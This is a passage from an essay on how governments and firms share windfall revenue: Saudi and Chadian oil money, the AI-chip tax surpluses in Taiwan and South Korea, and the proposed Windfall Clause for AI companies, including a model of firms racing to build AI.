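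The theory explains why a ruler can refuse to share power, but he may still share money because that can be a cheap way to stay in office.

### What Saudi citizens received before 2011

American companies found oil in Saudi Arabia in 1938, under a concession that King Abdulaziz had granted five years earlier. They kept most of the profit until 1950, when they agreed to split it equally with his government. Between 1973 and 1980 the state bought out the companies' joint venture, Aramco. No parliament or independent court could then stop the royal family from spending the oil money as it liked.

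The ruling family was giving away land even before it had oil. Recipients could resell the land, and Beblawi notes that the government was the most generous buyer. Merchants profited from laws that made foreign companies sell through local agents. Other citizens could take a share of the proceeds for lending their names to foreigners who wanted to run a business. Beblawi writes that citizenship was becoming "a sort of financial asset".

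Most people gained through free schools and hospitals, cheap petrol and electricity, and government jobs. Up to 80% of Gulf citizens worked in the public sector in the 1990s, according to World Bank figures cited in *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017). Beblawi describes civil servants who thought their main duty was to be in the office during working hours.

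This became harder to afford. Gray notes that the Saudi population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980 and that oil income per person never returned to its 1970s level. By about 2010 official unemployment was 11%, but he thought the true figure was 15% to 20% or more, and higher among the young. He argues that the early theorists exaggerated how free these rulers were, because rulers who could avoid elections still had to keep enough people content.

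### The spending packages of 2011

The Arab uprisings tested this. King Abdullah was abroad for medical treatment when they began, and he announced the first package on the day he came home.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January | Tunisia's president flees to Saudi Arabia |
| 11 February | Egypt's president resigns |
| 23 February | Abdullah announces benefits worth about $36 billion |
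| 11 March | Police fill Riyadh on a planned "day of rage", and few people protest |
| 14 March | Saudi troops enter Bahrain to support its king against protesters |
| 18 March | Abdullah announces benefits worth about $93 billion |

Together the packages came to about a quarter of the previous year's national income, although the government would spend the money over several years. The largest item was $67 billion for 500,000 homes. Abdullah also made a 15% cost-of-living allowance for public employees permanent and gave them two months' extra pay. He set a minimum wage of 3,000 riyals ($800) a month for Saudis who worked for the state, and promised 2,000 riyals a month to those looking for work. The interior ministry was to hire 60,000 more people, which would create jobs and strengthen the police. Religious institutions also received money, less than two weeks after the most senior clerics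 had declared protest un-Islamic.

High oil prices explain part of this generosity. Qatar raised civil servants' basic pay by 60% in September 2011, although it had seen no serious protests. But oil had been even more expensive in 2008, when the Saudi government made much smaller concessions, so the timing of the 2011 packages suggests that governments also feared unrest. Payments did not always prevent protests. Bahrain's king promised every family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) three days before the protests planned for 14 February, and huge crowds came out anyway.

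The Saudi packages left out foreigners, who held about nine in ten private-sector jobs. The homes, the minimum wage and the unemployment benefit were for Saudis. The 2010 census counted 27.1 million residents, of whom 8.4 million were foreigners. The $130 billion came to about $7,000 per citizen, compared with about $4,800 each if it had been divided among all residents. Migrants had little chance to object, since under the sponsorship system most needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country.

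Citizens gained almost no political power. The interior ministry banned all demonstrations on 5 March. In September Abdullah announced that women could vote in later municipal elections, but the councils had few powers and the king still appointed the national consultative assembly.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor reject payments made only in years when they threaten to revolt if they expect such years to be rare. The Saudi government partly avoided this problem by offering public jobs and permanent pay rises, which are harder to withdraw than a one-off bonus. In September 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, it cut public employees' allowances, then restored them seven months later amid online calls for protests.

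Saudi Arabia was more successful at introducing taxes. It began a 5% sales tax in 2018, alongside cash payments to poorer households, and tripled the rate in 2020. No national election followed. A state that needs its people's taxes may have more reason to bargain with them, but it can also collect the taxes and still refuse to bargain.

### Equatorial Guinea

A ruler who feels safer can share much less, as in Equatorial Guinea. Natural resources made up more than 99% of the country's exports in 2010, according to figures in Chirkova's review. The discovery of a large oil field in 1995 raised national income to roughly $20,000 a person by 2008, yet a 2006 household survey found about three quarters of people in poverty. In 2004 a US Senate investigation found that one Washington bank had held up to $700 million for the government, the president and his relatives. A French court later convicted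 the president's son of embezzlement.

Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since a coup in 1979. The country has few people, his government has crushed most organised opposition, and Moroccan soldiers guarded him for years. He did not depend on his citizens for taxes or protection, while the Saudi king at least needed Saudis to staff his police.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Both countries were autocracies before they earned oil money, so they cannot show whether oil prevents democracy. Researchers have instead compared large numbers of countries, mainly to test whether there is a "resource curse", the disputed finding that countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse government or slower growth.

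Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops did not. Ross suggested three reasons: governments with oil can buy support with low taxes and public spending, they can pay for more repression, and oil wealth may not bring the education and varied jobs that lead people elsewhere to demand a say in government.

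Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to this kind of comparison. If one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy for a century before finding oil and still scores 2 afterwards, while its neighbour without oil always scores 8, comparing the two makes oil look harmful even though the first country's score never changed. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic.

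Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data by period. They agreed that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980, which an average over two centuries would hide. Foreign companies had kept much of the rent until nationalisation gave it to governments, and dictators with that money were less likely to give way to democracy. Saudi Arabia fits their explanation, since its government had to share the profit until it bought out Aramco.

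Smith and Waldner doubt that the curse is general even after 1980. Latin American oil producers became democratic, African and South-East Asian ones had mixed records, and Middle Eastern ones stayed autocratic. They trace most of the apparent effect to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and think the smallest of these distort the data through survivorship bias. A larger neighbour would probably have absorbed a tiny sheikhdom without oil, so such states do not appear in the data as autocracies without oil. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a curse, and find that oil may have helped some new democracies to last.

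The political scientist Thad Dunning suggests why oil might help democracy. Where a few families own most of the wealth outside oil, they fear that poor voters will tax them. Oil gives those voters another source of money for schools and pensions, so the rich have less reason to support a coup. His 2008 book *Crude Democracy* finds this pattern in Latin America, where oil-rich dictatorships were more likely than others to democratise, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. Venezuela kept competitive elections for decades after 1958 while its neighbours came under military rule. But its income per person peaked in 1977, and its democracy weakened after years of falling oil income.

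Another group of studies looks at economic growth. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, whose conclusion about weak institutions supports the usual explanation of Norway's success, used data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They rated institutions such as courts and the civil service from 0 to 1. If q is that rating and R is a country's exports of raw materials as a share of its income, their estimate of the effect on yearly growth, in percentage points, is

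R × (−14.3 + 15.4q)

For a country with average institutions (q = 0.5) and raw material exports worth 10% of its income, this comes to about −0.7 points a year. The effect reaches zero when q is about 0.93, and only 15 of the 87 countries rated that high. The proposed explanation is that ambitious people can either produce something or grab a share of the rent, and weak institutions make grabbing more profitable.

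Oil may also weaken public institutions. Clase (2026), in *The "Resource Curse"*, describes a simulation by Princeton researchers in which resource income erodes institutions, and weaker institutions then make a country more dependent on resources. A simulation can only show that such a trap is possible, but the researchers also cite real data in which every 1% of national income from resources goes with a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of national income collected as tax. A country that gets 40% of its income from oil would collect about 8 points less. The evidence that oil states tax their people less is therefore stronger than the evidence that this keeps dictators in power.

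*Resource curse in autocracies* (Zakharov 2018) models how a dictator who receives a windfall divides the state's income between developing the country and protecting his own position. Suppose spending $2 billion on security would make him completely safe, and each dollar up to that point improves his chances equally. Suppose also that staying in office is worth as much to him as another $3 billion of development. Under the formula Zakharov uses for the dictator's preferences, his best choices are as follows.

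| State's income | Development | Security |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | $0.13 billion | $1.37 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |

An extra $500 million makes the public much worse off. Development matters most to the dictator if he loses office, because he then has nothing else to enjoy, so he wants development less as his hold on power becomes safer. Zakharov finds that the problem is smaller where legislatures, courts or term limits make each further gain in security more expensive.

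### Chad's law of 1999

Chad tried to constrain its ruler before the oil money arrived. Companies had found oil there by the early 1970s, but civil war and low prices kept it in the ground. Idriss Déby, a former army commander, seized power in 1990. At the end of that decade, Chad's 8.5 million or so people lived on roughly a dollar a day each.

The oil could reach the sea only through a pipeline across Cameroon, and the project would cost $3.7 billion. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil would pay for most of it, but they and their banks insisted on an international development agency as a partner. The World Bank agreed to join if Chad promised to spend the income on reducing poverty. Chad's 1999 law was therefore an advance commitment, like the pledges some people now want from AI companies, with a foreign lender to enforce it.

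The law covered the royalties that companies paid on the oil they produced and the dividends from the state's stake in the pipeline. *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), a study by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, describes the division of the royalties.

| Use | Out of $100 in royalties |
|---|---|
| Savings fund for future generations | $10.00 |
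| Oil-producing region | $4.50 |
| Priority sectors, such as health, schools and roads | $72.00 |
| General budget | $13.50 |

The companies would pay the money into an account in London, from which Chad would first repay its loans for the project. A committee of nine would then approve spending from the oil income. According to the World Bank's *Management Response* to a complaint about the project, its members were the heads of the treasury and central bank, a Supreme Court judge, two members of parliament, and one representative each from the trade unions, human rights groups, religious communities and women's organisations. One of the members of parliament had to come from the opposition.

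### From the first oil to the Bank's exit

The first dispute came in 2000, when the companies paid Chad a $25 million bonus that the law did not cover. The government said it had spent $4.5 million of it on defence. The Bank and the International Monetary Fund responded by delaying a decision on debt relief. By April 2001, Chad had frozen the rest of the bonus, agreed to an audit and set up the oversight committee.

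Oil began to flow in October 2003, about a year early. The Bank had assumed a price of $15.25 a barrel, but the price averaged $65 from 2004 to 2007. By the end of 2008 Chad had received almost $4.4 billion, 17 times the forecast.

Déby's position was becoming less secure. War in Sudan's Darfur region had spread across the border, and in 2005 he angered opponents by removing the limit on presidential terms. His government asked the Bank to loosen the law, and the Bank asked it to wait. On 29 December 2005 Chad changed the law anyway. It abolished the savings fund, used the $36 million in it to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priority sectors.

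The economics minister, quoted in GlobalCapital's *World Bank suspends Chad loans*, said the government needed more flexibility to reduce poverty. The Bank suspended about $124 million in payments on 6 January, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006), and blocked withdrawals from the London account.

Chad and the Bank reached a new agreement in July 2006. Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors, which no longer included security, and the Bank accepted the end of the savings fund. In 2007 Chad spent only about 58% on these sectors, largely because military spending rose sharply. Rebels attacked the capital in February 2008. That August the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans early. Chad paid back $65.7 million in September, and the Bank left the project.

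### Why each safeguard gave way

The law was easy to change because it took only an ordinary vote in a parliament that supported the president. Alaska, by contrast, had protected its oil savings in its constitution, so only voters could release them. Chad's government told the Bank's evaluators that parliament had acted on its own, at the request of civil society groups. The evaluators did not believe this, given the letters the government had been sending the Bank all year.

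The savings fund had no one to defend it because nobody was receiving anything from it yet. The oil region's share survived the change in the law, and by 2008 it had paid for markets, electricity, clean water and small loans in the south. The share was also small, which may have made it less tempting to take. Still, comparing these two parts of the same law supports the idea that visible recipients help a rule last.

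The London account worked only while the companies paid into it. In 2006, at Chad's request, they stopped for a time and obtained a waiver from the lenders. One person told the evaluators that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". According to unconfirmed reports, the government had threatened to nationalise the oil. The companies had already built their wells and pipeline and had far more to lose than the Bank did.

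The Bank's loans gave it less leverage over Chad as the oil money grew. In 2000 the Bank was lending Chad $78 million for the project, about 70% of the government's yearly revenue. The sum Chad repaid in 2008 was less than two weeks of that year's oil income. This probably explains why Chad gave in within months over the bonus but defied the Bank five years later.

The oversight committee could approve or reject spending plans, but it could not enforce its decisions and had too few staff to follow them up. Ministries seldom answered its questions. In 2008 the government replaced every member except the chairman without consulting the organisations they were supposed to represent.

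The spending targets were also flawed because they measured money spent on a sector, regardless of what it bought. New blocks of classrooms cost about twice as much as those built from the ordinary budget, and some had no teachers. The government built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres without providing the staff, equipment and medicines to run them. The original division did not cover company income taxes, which began in 2006.

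The evaluators blame the failure mainly on Chad's government and think no other design would have succeeded unless the government was committed to it. The government blames the rebels. Both explanations can be true, because a ruler fighting for survival has a strong reason to break a promise about schools. Some critics thought the Bank should have waited until Chad had better institutions. The evaluators reply that waiting a few years would not have been enough, and that with oil prices rising the companies would have built the pipeline anyway.

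They also argue that Chadians were better off than they would have been without the Bank's involvement. Priority sectors received 49% of spending from the government's own money in 2004–06 and 58% in 2007. Paved roads grew from 300 kilometres in 2001 to 1,200 in 2008, and the share of people with access to clean water rose from 34% to 48%. Child mortality did not improve.

The Bank briefly considered paying part of the money directly to households, as Alaska does, but rejected the idea as impractical and too great an intrusion on a sovereign government. In 2014, after the Bank had left, Chad borrowed about $1.4 billion from the commodity trader Glencore to buy Chevron's share of the oil fields, and agreed to repay the loan in oil. Oil prices collapsed later that year, and the repayments took much of the oil income that remained.

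## Taiwan and South Korea: public payments in the AI chip boom

In November 2025, Taiwan began paying NT$10,000 (about US$330) to almost every citizen, although it had no rule for sharing revenue like the detailed one Chad wrote for its oil money and soon broke. The payments came from higher tax revenue than the government expected, partly because of AI. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and many of the servers that hold them, while two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make much of the memory. Neither country introduced a tax on AI, but both collected far more from existing taxes. South Korea put the extra revenue into a fund, and its ruling party began to push for cash payments only in late 2026.

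### How cash got into a tariff bill

Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and his cabinet belong to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and its allies have outnumbered the DPP in the legislature since 2024, so the government cannot pass a budget alone. In April 2025 the cabinet proposed a NT$410 billion package to soften the effect of American tariffs, including NT$100 billion for Taipower, the state electricity company. The KMT removed the Taipower money, according to TVBS News, and added the cash payment. The law passed on 11 July with a higher ceiling of NT$545 billion (Taipei Times, 2025).

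The cabinet objected that it would have to borrow the money. Later that month voters rejected a campaign to recall KMT legislators, and the DPP's secretary-general admitted that the cash had been a significant issue in the vote. The cabinet then accepted the payment. In October the legislature approved the final budget, which set aside NT$236 billion for the payment, enough for 23.6 million people, according to Taipei Times (2025).

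The payment went to citizens, foreign permanent residents and foreign spouses, under the same rules as a 2023 cash payment (FWA, 2025). Most migrant workers therefore received nothing, as in Saudi Arabia in 2011.

### What the surplus consisted of

Taiwanese politicians and newspapers call tax revenue above the official forecast "over-collected tax". The Control Yuan, the state's watchdog, objects to the phrase in its June 2026 *調查報告* (investigation report) because nobody paid more than the law required. The finance ministry had forecast too little revenue, as it did in nine of the ten years from 2015 to 2024.

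A government can collect more than it forecast and still run a deficit. Suppose it expects to collect 100 and spend 110, so it plans to borrow 10. If it collects 106, it has an "excess" of 6 but must still borrow 4. If it then pays out the 6 in cash, it must borrow the full 10.

The argument in 2025 was about tax receipts in 2024, which exceeded the forecast by NT$528 billion across all levels of government. The central government received NT$376 billion of the excess. The table divides that sum using the Control Yuan's figures and the ministry's totals for each tax. The company tax figure is an estimate that assumes the central government received its usual 90% share.

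| Central government taxes, 2024 (NT$ billion) | Forecast | Collected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on share sales | 209 | 288 | 79 |
| Company income tax | 843 | 1,008 | 165 |
| All other taxes | 1,262 | 1,394 | 131 |
| Total | 2,314 | 2,690 | 376 |

The tax on share sales has the clearest link to AI. In *Tax revenue climbs 7.9％, exceeding budget target*, Hsu quotes a ministry statistician who attributed the 46% rise in revenue from this tax to "artificial intelligence-stock fever". The tax took about 0.25% of the value of shares sold that year, whether the seller had made or lost money, so heavy trading was enough to increase revenue.

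Company tax revenue grew by only 3.6%, because many firms outside technology were struggling. It exceeded the forecast mostly because the forecast was about NT$130 billion below the previous year's revenue. Only about NT$35 billion of the excess was growth over that year. The excess from the tax on share sales makes up 21% of the total surplus, and adding the growth in company tax brings this to NT$114 billion, or 30%. AI therefore probably explains between a fifth and a third of the surplus. This estimate is rough because some share trading had nothing to do with AI, while AI also raised dividends and suppliers' sales, which count under other taxes.

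Most of the AI money arrived after the payment. Companies settle their tax the year after they earn a profit, so tax receipts in 2024 largely reflected 2023 profits. Total receipts in 2025 fell slightly short of the forecast. In the first ten months of 2026, they rose by NT$850 billion, according to a DPP legislator quoted in 報新聞's *普發現金2萬特別條例三讀 50票贊成46票反對* (2026). That is an increase of about 26% over the same months of 2025.

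### What ordinary taxes catch and miss

When an American cloud company buys Taiwanese servers, the manufacturer pays tax on its profit, its Taiwanese shareholders pay tax on their dividends, and anyone who sells its shares pays tax on the sale. Because these taxes already existed, Taiwan did not have to decide which companies count as AI companies, or define a normal year's profit as Britain did for its excess profits duty. The companies had no new tax to fight, so the dispute was between political parties over money the state already had.

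These taxes leave most of the gain with the owners. Taiwan's company tax rate is 20%, compared with 78% on Norwegian oil profits. Its business tax, a form of sales tax, raises little from the boom because exporters can reclaim it. 張 (2025) reports that strong exports reduced business tax receipts in October 2025. A country with no AI industry would have little extra profit to tax in this way.

### The bidding in 2026

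In August 2026 President Lai announced a second NT$10,000 payment in the 2027 budget, costing NT$235.7 billion, and justified it by pointing to the growth of AI industries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget* (2026). His party had adopted its opponents' policy within about a year. The day after the announcement, the KMT asked him to double the payment.

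Taipei Times' *KMT sends NT$20,000 cash handout bill to second reading* (2026) reports the reasoning of Fu Kun-chi, the KMT's leader in the legislature. He expected 2026 revenue to exceed the forecast by more than NT$1 trillion, and said that if the excess reached NT$2 trillion the next year, the payment should be NT$40,000. This is close to a formula that would return about 47% of any excess to the public, but the KMT's bill provided for only one payment.

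The bill passed by 50 votes to 46 on 20 November, eight days before local elections. The small Taiwan People's Party (TPP) voted against it with the DPP, but 13 DPP legislators whose votes could have defeated it did not vote.

The finance minister said the government would have to borrow NT$385.7 billion for the payment, because only NT$85.7 billion of earlier surpluses remained uncommitted. A KMT legislator quoted in 沈 (2026), *含普發兩萬任內共11次不副署 卓揆：擋下逾1兆違憲支出*, replied that the year's extra revenue would leave more than NT$400 billion after local governments took their half. Both figures could be right, because the government had other plans for the new revenue. On the day of the vote, legislators also passed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, which included energy subsidies and drones.

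On 4 December Premier Cho Jung-tai refused to countersign the act, so it cannot take effect. The cabinet argued that the legislature had usurped its power to draw up budgets, that future generations would have to repay the debt, and that legislators had skipped committee review, according to *立院三讀通過普發2萬特別條例 卓榮泰決定不予副署 政院提三大理由* (許, 2026). The smaller payment isn't certain either, since people will receive it before the Lunar New Year only if the legislature passes the whole 2027 budget by 5 January. Each side can therefore block the other's payment, although both say they want to share the gains from AI.

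It is unclear whether the larger offer won the KMT any votes. The DPP won back Taichung in the local elections, and the KMT's leader apologised for her party's results.

### South Korea's fund

South Korea's debate began with company profits. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung and several ministers called for a discussion of how to use chipmakers' excess gains, partly to narrow the pay gap between large and small firms. Swedish unions had started from a similar gap between strong and weak employers. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) describes a clash between business and unions over how far the state should intervene in company earnings.

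On 5 July, the government and ruling party announced a plan that used only tax revenue. A "future response fund" would finance AI and chip projects and help young people find homes and jobs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. In August, the budget ministry added education and regional economies to the fund's planned uses, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026).

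The fund now has reserves of about 129 trillion won and plans to spend 39 trillion won ($29.6 billion) in 2027. Despite the boom, household income after inflation fell by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and retail sales in October had their steepest monthly fall since July 2020. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ruling party's chairman, Kim Min-seok, responded by proposing a national dividend, or "K-Bonus", from excess tax revenue.

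The party's policy chief suggested that the government had discretion over about 20% of the fund. A fifth of next year's spending would be 7.8 trillion won, or roughly 150,000 won (about $115) a person. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute, a research organisation, replied that the 20% rule only allows the government to adjust existing programmes. A new payment would need a supplementary budget and parliament's approval. As of early December, the K-Bonus was still a proposal.

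### Debt, defence and inflation

Critics in both countries say that cash payments now will lead to more debt later. Taiwan's recent history partly supports them. Between 2021 and 2024 the central government collected about NT$1.39 trillion more than forecast but used only NT$125 billion for extra debt repayment. Its total debt rose from NT$5.6 trillion to NT$5.9 trillion, which is about NT$252,000 a person. The cabinet's record on debt is therefore no better than its opponents' plans, though it did use some of the extra revenue to borrow less than it had intended.

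Taiwan also faces a military threat from China. In November 2025 the government asked for NT$1.25 trillion in special defence spending, and in May 2026 the legislature approved NT$780 billion (Nishanth P and Sankar, *Taiwan passes scaled-back defence spending bill*). The NT$470 billion difference is almost exactly what the NT$20,000 payment would have cost. The defence money covers the years to 2033, so the legislature was not choosing directly between weapons and cash, but the comparison is awkward for the KMT.

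South Korea's opposition People Power Party calls the K-Bonus an attempt to buy votes and points out that the central bank raised interest rates three times in the second half of 2026 to contain inflation. A payment of 7.8 trillion won would be only about 0.3% of national income, so it would probably add little to prices. A much larger payment from the fund's reserves would be harder to defend.

Tax revenue from chips is also unreliable. The Control Yuan compared tax receipts with forecasts in 11 countries and found that South Korea's fell short by 13.5% in 2023 and 8% in 2024, around the time of a slump in the chip industry. A government that had promised a yearly payment during an earlier boom would have had to borrow or cut services to keep paying it.

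### Why the payments have stayed one-off

The Control Yuan found no binding rule on what Taiwan must do with revenue above the forecast. Each payment therefore needs its own law or budget item, and the parties argue each time over the amount and who gets credit. The TPP wants to write the conditions and procedure for refunds into the Budget Act, so that they become a system instead of "a momentary favour from those in power", according to 愛傳媒's *卓榮泰宣布拒發兩萬元現金 還要求總預算案要先過才會春節前普發1萬* (2026). The party voted against the NT$20,000 payment partly because no such rule existed. The KMT also wants a law on surpluses, with tighter control of borrowing, while the DPP would spend any remaining surplus on water pipes and rural infrastructure.

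If the trigger were based on the forecast, the finance ministry, which makes the forecast, could eliminate the payment by predicting more revenue and putting the money in the ordinary budget. Even with honest forecasts, payments would be erratic. The rule would have produced payments for 2021 to 2024, none for 2025 and a very large one for 2026. Alaska's formula is steadier because it uses five years of income from a fund, but Taiwan has no such fund. South Korea has one, but households have no claim on its money.

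Taiwan's one lasting commitment is to children. A law passed in July 2026 pays NT$60,000 a year into a savings account for each citizen under 18, to encourage people to have more children, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan passes law granting annual NT$60,000 child savings deposits* (2026). With a little over 3 million children, this could cost around NT$190 billion a year, not much less than the cost of the 2025 payment. A later legislature could repeal the law, but that would end deposits that millions of families had come to expect.

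## The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Taiwan and South Korea, by contrast, had to argue about their AI revenue after it arrived. The oil law that Chad's government broke was also an advance commitment, but companies would adopt the Windfall Clause voluntarily, and no parliament would have to act.

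The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a firm could pay its shareholders as usual on profits of up to, say, a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with all of humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a detailed legal and financial proposal.

### How much a firm would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a firm's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A "windfall function" sets the firm's contribution and works like income tax bands, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The thresholds rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the function with the bands below, converted here into dollars using the forecast of $126.3 trillion for gross world product in 2026 from the IMF's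 *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 | Rate on this slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

A firm that earned $500 billion would owe 1% of the $374 billion above the first threshold, or $3.7 billion. A firm that earned $2.5 trillion would owe $11.4 billion on the second slice and $247.4 billion on the third. That comes to about $259 billion, or 10% of its profit.

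The firm always keeps at least half of any extra dollar, so it never gains by earning less. The 1% rate is roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and is mainly meant to get firms used to paying before the sums become large.

In 2018 only the Saudi oil company Aramco earned enough to reach the second band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached the third. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, would owe nothing.

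*The Windfall Clause* defines a windfall as profits above about 1% of world output, whether or not investors needed the prospect of those profits to invest. A firm that invested $1 billion and earned profits of $100 billion a year would owe nothing under the clause, although most of that gain would be a windfall in the economic sense.

### Why a firm might sign

Promising to share windfall profits costs a firm little if it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year and adjusting for the 1% chance, they put the cost of signing at $649 million. Their formula discounts the payments too heavily, and the usual method gives about $1.1 billion. Either sum is small for a permanent commitment. The drug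 company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away more than $400 million in that year alone.

But the cost rises quickly as a firm's prospects improve. If a firm in 2026 had a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2040, signing would cost it about $141 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this and call the project time-sensitive.

In return, the firm could hope for goodwill from customers and easier recruiting. *The Windfall Clause* cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though a gap that large probably has other causes too. The firm might also face less risk of heavy taxes or nationalisation. A government that seized the company would anger other countries whose citizens expected a share of its profits.

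Fear of criticism and nationalisation has led at least one company to offer money for social welfare. Union Minière, a Belgian firm, made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

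### Whether directors may promise the money

More large American companies have their legal home in Delaware than in any other state. Delaware lets companies give to charity, but directors must act in the company's interests. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' judgment, and will accept a benefit to the company as vague as goodwill. They also require gifts to be reasonable, and use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide.

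A firm earning $2.5 trillion would give slightly more than that limit, and one earning 10% of world output would give about 18% of its profit. Exceeding the limit may not matter much, since in *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the court approved a gift to a museum that one side valued at 15% to 17% of the company's net income.

O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on a different argument, that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. Earlier that year investors had valued the company at $100 million. When he used the options in 2012 and 2013, they brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth far less when the board granted them, although $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for a company of that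 size.

This argument is strongest for firms that will probably never owe anything. Directors can plausibly say that goodwill is worth $1 billion to a large company, but they would find it harder to defend a promise with an expected cost of $141 billion.

### Who could enforce it

The firm would sign its contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and pass it on. If the distributor promised something in return, such as setting up aid programmes, the agreement would be an ordinary contract. American courts also enforce many one-sided promises to charities. In a standard legal example, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The estate must pay the rest because the university continued its fundraising campaign after the promise.

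Under Delaware law, shareholders would normally have to sue within three years of the signing, so they could not put off objecting until the profits arrived. Even if they won, a court would be reluctant to cancel the rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

A contract is less useful if both sides want to change it. A distributor that relied on the firm for its running costs might agree to terms easier on the firm, and the intended recipients might never find out. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside party the right to sue a fund's managers if they misuse the money. That party would also need the right to sue the firm.

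### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to do as much good as possible with each dollar, resist corruption, have the consent of the people it serves and be acceptable to the firms. They sketch three designs. In the first, experts from several countries would make grants, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The second would be a trust that belongs equally to everyone alive. The third would pay for AI projects that serve the United Nations' development goals.

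The trust resembles Alaska's dividend, but the money would be split among far more people. If the firm earning $2.5 trillion paid its $259 billion to the world's 8.3 billion people, each would receive about $31 a year. Even a firm earning a tenth of world output would provide only about $275 each. Those sums would matter to the poorest people, but they would do little for an American who had lost her job to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which finds that malaria prevention and some other health programmes do more good per dollar than cash.

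Critics may object that a private company should not choose who benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that all of humanity should have a say, and suggest electing some of the decision-makers or letting individuals challenge spending in court. But signing is voluntary, so a firm could refuse a design that gave it too little influence. The clause would also leave the firm in full control of its AI.

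### Whether the clause could make AI safer

Firms might have a better reason to sign if the clause protected them from one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which firms race to build AI powerful enough to transform society.

Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1. Enmity, e, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. When e is 0, a firm values a rival's win as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

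When every firm knows the others' capabilities, a leader that is Δ ahead of its nearest rival chooses

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The leader would like to be more careful but would then lose the race.

Under the clause, the winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Firms value that money less than money they keep, and d measures how much less, on the same scale as enmity. Enmity then falls from e to

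e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

The loser now benefits from the winner's donations, so losing is less bad and the leader has less need to hurry. Suppose firms value a donated dollar at three quarters of a dollar they keep, so d is 0.25. If they pledge two thirds of the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which equals the lead, so the leader chooses full safety.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
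|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 18% | 47% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Two thirds | 100% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Both firms do much better when they pledge two thirds. The middle row applies O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative bands to a firm earning 10% of world output. Safety improves only slightly, so a clause meant to prevent a dangerous race would have to require far larger pledges.

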